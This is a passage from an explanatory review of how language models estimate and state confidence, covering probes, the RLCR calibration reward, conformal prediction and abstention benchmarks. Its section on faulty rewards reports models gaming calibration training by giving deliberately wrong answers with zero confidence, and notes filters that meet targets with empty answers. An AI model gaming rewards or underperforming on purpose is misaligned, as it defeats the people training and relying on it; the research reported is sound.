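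Xi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of probes with other methods on a reasoning model. These are their results for Qwen3-14B, with the three less familiar sets averaged. They fitted the probe and both corrections only on trivia questions.

| ECE | Trivia | Other factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.251 | 0.695 |
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
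| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.294 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.056 |

A simple correction worked as well as the probe on familiar questions, but the probe did better when the questions changed, as they usually do for a general assistant. The tests covered only short factual questions and two open models, the larger with 14 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to much larger commercial models.

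For someone with access only to a chat service, the sensible choice is to ask the model for several candidate answers with a probability for each, and to repeat the question if an error would be serious. A developer with access to the model's activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong can probably get better confidence estimates by training a probe.

### The same wrong answer every time

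Repeated sampling measures how much an answer depends on the random choice of tokens, so it can expose a guess, but a false belief that the model learned in training will appear in every sample. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0 and its agreement is 100%, the same scores it would get for answering "Canberra" ten times. Taking 100 samples instead of ten would only confirm that the model always answers "Sydney".

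Other methods also have trouble with such errors. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions in four versions, with the correct option in a different position each time. When the model chose the same wrong answer in all four, every source of confidence they tested stayed between 0.65 and 0.89. The probe gave 0.67, although its training data included answers marked as wrong.

Comparing a model's answer with a second model's can improve the confidence estimate if the second model doesn't share the first one's mistake. Wang and Zhang cite work by Xue and colleagues in which this helped even when the second model was weaker. Letting several agents discuss the question is less dependable. In Wang and Zhang's tests of one such method, agents with a minority answer seemed to yield too readily to the majority, which can strengthen a shared error. If models have learned the same misconception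 from similar training text, only outside evidence, such as a reliable document or a calculation, can reveal it.

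## Can a model be trained to say how sure it is?

The methods described so far estimate confidence for a model that has already been trained. Developers can also train the model to state its confidence accurately, but the usual reward doesn't encourage this because it depends only on whether the answer is right.

In July 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward that also depends on the stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives

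1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

This is the usual reward minus the Brier score of that one answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

### Why the reward works

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

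The best confidence is therefore q = p, because any other value lowers the average score. The model then scores p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

Not every proper scoring rule has this last property. The Brier score alone is perfect for a model that writes nonsense and reports 0% confidence, so the point for a right answer has to be worth more than this easy way out. With a logarithmic penalty it isn't. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). The best confidence is still p, but the expected reward is then

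p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so the model would score higher by answering incorrectly on purpose. Doubling the Brier penalty causes the same problem at lower probabilities.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Logarithmic penalty | Double Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
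| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate that a deliberate error earns a model more reward than its best answer when that answer's chance of being right is below about 65% with the logarithmic penalty, or below 50% with the doubled Brier penalty. RLCR already uses the heaviest Brier penalty that avoids this problem.

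Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the answering threshold. In an exam with threshold t, an error loses t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores 0. The model answers when its confidence exceeds t and otherwise abstains. They prove that every reward with both desired properties is a weighted average of the model's exam scores across thresholds, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. For RLCR the weight on each threshold is 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count more than high ones. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a single penalty each learned one level of caution. RLCR in effect rewards good decisions at every threshold, so the user can choose one later.

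### Do models exploit a faulty reward?

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic penalty on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options, with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw. It could also reply "−1" with zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave that reply almost every time, with 0% accuracy and a perfect calibration score. The model trained with RLCR kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this problem on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy there was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

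Tan and colleagues did find the problem on ordinary questions, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. In one version of HotpotQA they removed two paragraphs at random, which made some questions much harder. On the hard questions, accuracy was 21.0% with the usual right-or-wrong reward, 20.3% with RLCR's reward, 9.6% with the double Brier penalty and 2.0% with the logarithmic penalty. The double penalty reduced accuracy less on easy questions, from 62.7% to 53.0%. This fits the theory, because a deliberate error increases the expected reward only when the model is unlikely to be right. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the double Brier and logarithmic penalties both reduced accuracy almost to zero, while RLCR's reward lowered it by about two points.

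The theory doesn't predict everything that happens in training. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the hard ones was only 32% with the usual reward, yet the logarithmic penalty lowered it by less than five percentage points. One reward that meets all the theory's conditions still cut accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easier of the difficult mathematics problems.

### The main experiment

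Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote 32 responses to each question, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

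They compared the result with the same model trained on the usual reward and then asked for its confidence. They also trained separate predictors to judge the second model's answers, including a linear probe on its activations and a classifier built from another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model. The last three columns show averages over six sets of questions unlike the training data, on subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics.

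| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Usual reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

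RLCR lost 0.9 points of accuracy on HotpotQA, well within the margin of error of about three points. The model trained on the usual reward gave at least 90% confidence for almost every answer, so its confidence was useless for finding errors. The classifier came close to RLCR on familiar questions, but it required running a second large model. On unfamiliar questions, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.58, while RLCR's hardly changed.

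One question was who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. Both trained models named someone else, but the one trained on the usual reward reported 100% confidence, while the RLCR model reported 25%.

In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier had the same ECE and a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR caught up after supervised fine-tuning on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but that version's accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

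The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the model trained on the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, but it also made responses less than half as long, so a company that pays per token might accept the higher error.

### The remaining error on unfamiliar questions

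An ECE of 0.21 is less than half of 0.46, but it is still large. The table lists the results for the six unfamiliar sets in order of accuracy and shows where the error lies. The last column gives the Brier score the model would have had if it had always stated its accuracy on that set as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
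| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The ECE was lowest on trivia, where accuracy was close to that on HotpotQA, and highest on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was lowest and highest respectively. These last two results show the hard-easy effect again. On SimpleQA the model must have been mostly overconfident, since 0% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.12. On CommonsenseQA it must have been mostly underconfident, since 100% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.09.

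The model's confidence clearly beat a constant only on trivia. Someone who already knew the model's accuracy on each kind of question could usually have got a better Brier score by using that accuracy as the confidence for every answer. But a constant can't help to identify doubtful answers, and RLCR's confidence did, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.55 on GPQA to 0.74 on GSM8K.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* traces part of the problem to the confidence levels a model tends to state before reinforcement learning begins. Three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, and they tended to state high confidence even when their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model writes. If a model states 30% in one response out of a hundred, training pushes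 it towards 30% by at most a hundredth of the difference in reward between the best and worst confidence. RLCR training on mathematics lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B, but its AUROC did not rise during training. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, the researchers propose adding supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and score each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A response's target confidence is the average of its score and the share of the question's responses that are right. If 60% of the responses to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which still average 0.6 across all the responses. The training data contain the same number of responses for each target value,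 so the model gets as much practice stating low confidence as high. The model learns to state confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

### Later methods

Three more methods from 2026 also build on RLCR or compare themselves with it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state a confidence r in its reasoning as well as the confidence q in its answer. They then subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

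λ(q − r)² if the answer is right, and λr² if it is wrong,

where λ is a weight that can differ between the two cases. The aim is to discourage high confidence in answers that rest on doubtful reasoning. But the extra penalty also changes which confidence pays best. With both weights at 1, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns most when the model states 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. The reward is therefore no longer proper, because it favours understatement.

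Understatement may still help in practice if models are otherwise overconfident on new material. The table shows how RL-ARC and the extra fine-tuning stage changed RLCR's results on unfamiliar questions. The two studies used different questions, so each row can be used only for a comparison with RLCR.

| Change to RLCR | Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning stage first | Qwen3-8B | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
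| RL-ARC | Qwen3-8B | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | Llama 8B | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.64 → 0.64 |

Accuracy rose slightly in every row. The ECE improved much more than the AUROC, so the new models' stated confidence matches their accuracy more closely but is hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC of 0.54 is barely above chance.

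The incentive to understate can't fully explain RL-ARC's lower ECE. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty on wrong answers, the ECE for Qwen2.5-7B fell further, to 0.15. Yet a model could avoid that penalty without changing q, by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning (r). Perhaps the model tends to state similar values for r and q, so training that lowers r also lowers q.

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) replace the right-or-wrong signal with an estimated probability of error. They sample several answers to each question and measure how widely the meanings spread, using an entropy calculated from numerical representations of the answers. They then use Platt scaling to convert this entropy to a probability of error, and train the model to state that probability for an answer it has already written. The reward is 1 minus the absolute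 difference between the stated probability and the target. An absolute difference is safe here because the target is a probability rather than an outcome of 0 or 1. After training, the model estimates its probability of error in a single response, without repeated sampling.

Qwen2.5-7B trained this way had an ECE of 0.072 on two sets of factual questions and 0.032 on school mathematics, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on the Brier score had 0.157 and 0.333. This is not a fair test of RLCR, because the Brier version's answers were fixed and it was not rewarded for correct ones. The two versions had nearly the same AUROC, so here too the gain was in the level of confidence. The training target is inherently limited because it depends on the question rather than the particular answer. Like other scores based on repeated sampling, it also misses misconceptions that appear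 in every sample.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, it might answer "tuberculosis, 40%; pneumonia, 30%; bronchitis, 30%". The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. In tests on medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, a response with three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from an RLCR model, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. The top answer had an ECE of 0.01 but was right in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The method therefore suits a doctor who wants a list of possibilities better than a patient who wants one answer.

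On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the top answer's ECE was 0.31, much worse than the 0.13 of ordinary RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Puri and colleagues note that exploration during training could in principle have corrected this but did not. A "none of the above" option, as in the prompt that worked best for Wang and Zhang, might help by taking up the remaining probability.

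### Does the number reflect anything inside the model?

A model could earn a decent calibration reward by learning to state 25% confidence on questions about obscure prizes, without checking its own answer. RLCR seems to teach a model somewhat more than that. When Damani and colleagues sampled 16 complete responses to each question, the model's stated confidence varied more than when they kept one answer fixed and resampled only its analysis of that answer. The confidence therefore depends partly on the particular reasoning and answer.

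Experiments on models' internal workings also suggest that stated confidence comes from an evaluation the model makes of its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered activations and blocked the flow of information between parts of the text. They found that a model forms this evaluation while it writes the answer, stores it at the position just after the answer, and retrieves it when it has to state a number. The stored evaluation accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain.

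However, the evaluation may not reliably predict whether the answer is right, and the stated confidence may not accurately reflect the evaluation. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, activations just before the answer explained at most 39% of the variation in stated confidence, and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small group of components that inflates stated confidence, and reports that intervening on it substantially improves calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence are unrelated. If some of the error comes from how the model reports its confidence, training could correct that part without teaching the model anything new about whether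 its answers are right. This would fit the results of the later methods, which lowered the ECE but barely changed the AUROC.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines a model trained to state its confidence. The training changed the model's output more on some examples than on others, in line with information that had built up in the reasoning, so the model had learned more than a format. The paper notes that it measured how much the training changed the model, not whether the answers were right, so it doesn't show that the stated confidence is an accurate probability.

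### Small models and checkable answers

All of these training experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The benefit of RLCR varied even among these small models. On HotpotQA, it reduced the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Larger models may gain less because they start out better calibrated, or they may be better at exploiting a reward.

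Published research on leading companies' own models is older. According to Damani and colleagues, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to predict its own success rate. Neither experiment shows how the companies train their current assistants.

The rewards also require a program that can mark each answer right or wrong. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors in automatic marking can make training unstable. Tan and colleagues warn that such errors may also distort the confidence a model learns, since it is trained to predict the mark. For a summary or personal advice, there may be no single mark to predict. Factual questions can also be difficult when the model lacks the information to answer them.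 Tan and colleagues leave open whether it should then reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence or give its best guess with confidence near zero.

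## When should a system answer, decline or hand over to a person?

A system that assigns a confidence to each answer can give the answer, decline, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. The simplest rule, selective prediction, is to answer whenever confidence exceeds a cut-off. If confidence is calibrated and the developer knows that one error cancels out the value of L right answers, the right cut-off is the answering threshold L/(1 + L). A hospital may not know L, but it may well be able to say that it will accept errors in at most 5% of answers.

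### Error rate and coverage

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions and gets 800 right. We sort the answers from most to least confident and let the system give only the top 200, then the top 400, and so on up to all 1,000. Coverage is the share of the questions for which the system gives its answer.

| Answers given | Coverage | Errors among the last 200 | Errors in total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
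| 200 | 20% | 4 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 400 | 40% | 12 | 16 | 4.0% |
| 600 | 60% | 24 | 40 | 6.7% |
| 800 | 80% | 50 | 90 | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 110 | 200 | 20.0% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. To meet a limit on the error rate, we find the highest coverage at which the curve is at or below that limit, and use the confidence of the last answer included as the cut-off. If errors are spread evenly within each group, the system can answer about 46% of questions with a limit of 5%, and about 73% with a limit of 10%.

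A limit on the average error rate allows some answers to be wrong more often than the limit. At 73% coverage, the answers just above the cut-off are wrong a quarter of the time, but the more confident answers bring the average down. Someone who wants every answer to have at least a 90% chance of being right should stop at about 40% coverage, because the next most confident group is right only 88% of the time.

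The curve also shows how informative the confidence is. It would be flat at 20% if the confidence carried no information, and would stay at zero up to 80% coverage if the confidence separated right from wrong answers perfectly. The area under the curve is about 0.07 here, compared with 0.20 for uninformative confidence and 0.02 for perfect separation. Platt scaling and other corrections that preserve the order of the answers leave the curve unchanged, so even badly calibrated confidence can work well if someone sets the cut-off from test results.

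Systems can be compared fairly only at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions they answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gives far fewer right answers. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, since the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

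### A cut-off with a guarantee

A cut-off that produced 5% errors in a test may produce more on new questions, simply because the test questions were lucky. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that allows for this. Its most common version, the split method, uses labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, give a general form of the procedure and a short proof. For short answers, it works as follows with 99 held-out questions and a 10% error allowance:

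1. The model answers all 99 questions and gives a confidence for each answer.
2. Each question receives a score, which is the lowest cut-off that would have stopped a wrong answer from reaching the user. The score is 0 if the answer is right and equals the model's confidence if the answer is wrong.
3. We sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. On a new question, the system answers only if its confidence is above the cut-off.

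With n examples and an error allowance α, the rule is to take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

Suppose 74 answers are right and 25 are wrong. The 74 lowest scores are then 0, and the 90th lowest is the 16th lowest confidence among the wrong answers, say 0.82. Nine wrong answers have higher confidence.

The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that the 99 questions and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case the cut-off is at least as high as the score, and the user doesn't receive a wrong answer. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated or even informative for the guarantee to hold, but if it is poor, the system will answer few questions.

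With 99 examples, the allowance also can't be lower than 1%, because 1% already requires the largest of the 99 scores. The 10% is an average over all the sets of 99 questions a developer might have drawn. For any particular set, the true rate typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points.

The 10% limit applies to the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, and an abstention counts as a success. Suppose 50 of the 74 right answers have a confidence above 0.82. The system then answers 59 of the 99 questions and gets nine wrong, which is 9% of the questions but 15% of the answers that users see. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also warns that these two rates differ.

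#### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

If two of the 20 statements in a biography are false, withholding the whole biography would also withhold 18 true ones. Mohri and Hashimoto remove only the doubtful statements. In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer and split it into separate claims. It then wrote five more answers to the same question and scored each claim by how many of those answers also contained it. The system deleted every claim that scored below a cut-off, and GPT-4 joined the rest into a paragraph.

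The split method sets this cut-off too. Each held-out answer's score is now the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true. With 99 held-out answers and a 10% allowance, using the 90th smallest score as the cut-off gives a new answer at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering. In an answer about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter deleted a date and place of birth and three supposed award nominations, but kept his newspaper career, books and teaching.

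The researchers checked by hand the answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80% when about half the claims were removed. The share rose by about 15 points on real search queries, where a quarter of the claims were removed, and by about 15 points in mathematics, where a tenth were removed. Each test used only 25 examples to set the cut-off and 25 to check it, and the share of answers without a false claim had a standard deviation of about nine points between random splits.

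An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a system can meet its target by returning empty answers. If the filter emptied 60% of answers and a quarter of the rest contained an error, 90% would still count as correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models given a document with the information they needed. At high targets, the filter often left answers that were empty or too thin to be useful. They recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question. They also found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

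#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee fails if new questions differ from the held-out ones. A cut-off set on questions about famous people may be too low for questions about obscure ones, because the model is more often confidently wrong about them. Chen and colleagues found that the filter's guarantee failed when the kind of question changed or when they added distracting material.

Even a change in the model's settings can break conformal prediction's guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, for which the method returns a set of options that should include the right one at least 90% of the time. They varied the temperature and the numerical precision of the model's weights, which companies often reduce to save memory. On one set of exam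 questions, the returned options included the right one 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same for calibration and use. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% in the worst case.

In the earlier example of temperature scaling, one option had a probability of 0.23 at a temperature of 1.94 but only 0.11 at a temperature of 1. If calibration at the higher temperature leads to a rule that keeps every option above 0.2, the same rule drops this option at the lower temperature, even if it is right. The damage varied greatly, and some mismatches instead made the sets larger than necessary. A developer who expects the settings to change can calibrate separately for each combination and use the most cautious cut-off, though this makes the sets larger.

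The guarantee also applies only to the average across all questions, so the risk in a single case can be much higher. Suppose 80% of questions are routine, and the system answers 2% of those and 42% of the rest wrongly. The overall error rate is 10%, which meets the guarantee, but a patient with an unusual illness faces a risk about four times as high. Calibrating separately for each kind of question would help, if the developer can recognise the kinds in advance and has enough examples of each.

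### Handing over to a person or a stronger model

Declining leaves the user without an answer, so many systems pass doubtful questions on instead. Low confidence seems the obvious reason to do so, but it is only half of what matters. If the model has a probability p of being right and the person has a probability q, handing over improves the result only if q is higher than p. Let an error cost L points, as before, and let the person's time cost h points. By the earlier formula, the model's answer scores p(1 + L) − L on average. The person's scores q(1 + L) − L − h, so handing over is better when

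q − p > h / (1 + L).

Suppose a company receives equal numbers of two kinds of question. On details buried in long documents, the model is right 70% of the time and a busy employee 60%. On the company's own customs, the model is right 90% of the time and the employee 99%. If the penalty is 1 point for an error and 0.1 for using the employee's time, the employee should take over whenever they are more than ten percentage points more likely to be right.

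| Who answers | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The model answers everything | 80% |
| The employee answers everything | 79.5% |
| The employee answers the questions on which the model is less confident | 75% |
| The employee answers the questions on which they are better | 84.5% |

A rule based only on the model's confidence sends the employee the wrong half of the questions, and the result is worse than either the model or the employee could achieve alone. The better rule takes the same amount of the employee's time, but it requires records of how well staff do on each kind of question, which are often harder to obtain than the model's confidence. If staff can handle only a fixed number of cases, they should get those with the largest difference between q and p.

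Low confidence is a more sensible guide when the alternative is a stronger model. The stronger model is at least as good on most questions, and it has more room to improve on the weaker model's answers where the weaker model is unsure. But the two models may share a misconception. If the user left out a needed fact, neither model can supply it, so the system should ask the user.

### Questions that have no answer

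*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 collections. Some lack a necessary detail. The paper gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, have no agreed answer, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or leave the user's intention unclear. Besides saying "I don't know", the paper also counts asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem as abstaining.

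Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Some models abstained on nearly all of a set of well-known questions with no known answer, but some almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing information. Size made almost no difference. Versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often when they should have. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

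Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. On unanswerable questions, two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the reasoning models often invented the number that a question had left out. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve abstention, and sometimes reduced it. These results fit the earlier argument about incentives, since the usual training problems all have an answer.

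Models often seem to detect a problem with a question even when they go on to answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the written reasoning contained doubt more often than the final answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally detect when a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. A prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention considerably without causing many needless abstentions, which also suggests that the models already had part of the ability.

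*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these written doubts to stop a model before it answers. A program counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" and, after every 250 tokens, divides the count by the length of the reasoning so far. If the result exceeds a cut-off, the program stops the model, and the system can then abstain or ask the user for clarification. The split method sets the cut-off from answerable questions alone, so the developer doesn't have to guess how users might phrase impossible ones. It records the highest value that each question reaches. With 99 questions and a 5% allowance, the cut-off is the 95th smallest of these values. The method guarantees a limit on how often the system stops on an answerable question, but not on how often it gives a wrong answer, and it doesn't guarantee how many impossible questions the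 system will catch.

#### Abstain-R1

Developers can also train models directly to handle these cases. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On an answerable question, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and "I don't know" scored −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" scored 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. The table shows results on their main test.

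| | Right, answerable questions | "I don't know", answerable questions | "I don't know", unanswerable questions | Correct explanation, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained with no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
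| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Before training, the model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. After training, it recognised more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, but it rose by ten points more when Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of training. Including them therefore made the gain on answerable questions smaller, although Liang and colleagues conclude that those questions did not suffer. Putting five examples in the prompt achieved most of the gain in abstention without any training. On a separate set of questions that resembled the training data less, abstention improved only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

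The reward trains the model to recognise impossible questions rather than to admit ignorance. On an answerable question, a wrong guess has no penalty, but "I don't know" loses a point. So even a model that cannot work out the answer scores best by guessing, unless it estimates that the question is probably unanswerable.

### What makes a model abstain?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from March 2026, investigates whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded its confidence in each option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty or subject. In all four models tested, the token probabilities and the model's stated confidence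 each improved the prediction. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence, after temperature scaling, was about 77%. The change around that point was gradual, with abstention becoming about 12 percentage points less likely for each ten-point rise in confidence.

GPT-4o's threshold of 77% corresponds to a penalty of about 3.3 points for an error, which is much more cautious than Gemma's threshold of 38.6%. GPT-4o's threshold is not fixed, though. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and advice that it was better to be safe than sorry.

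To test for a causal effect, the researchers altered Gemma's activations while it processed each question. They added or subtracted the difference between its activations on questions where it was very confident and those where it was less confident. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something related to confidence controls abstention, but it is less clear that confidence alone does. The researchers defined "confident" as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so their intervention may have acted partly on the choice to abstain itself.

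A model that uses its confidence to decide when to answer can still choose badly. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got only 69.1% of the rest right. If its answers were the same in both cases, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right.

The models also followed a confidence threshold set in the prompt only loosely. The researchers told GPT-4o to consult an all-knowing model whenever its confidence was below the threshold. At a confidence of 80%, it should have answered whenever the threshold was lower than that, but it already handed over half the time at a threshold of 46%. Given the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

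A small amount of training data can affect how often a model declines to answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, identified the fine-tuning examples with the largest estimated influence on abstention in four small models. Rewriting the responses in 2.5% of the examples as abstentions made the trained models abstain more often, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less often. Deleting the examples or giving them extra weight had no consistent effect.

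### Train the model to abstain or filter its answers?

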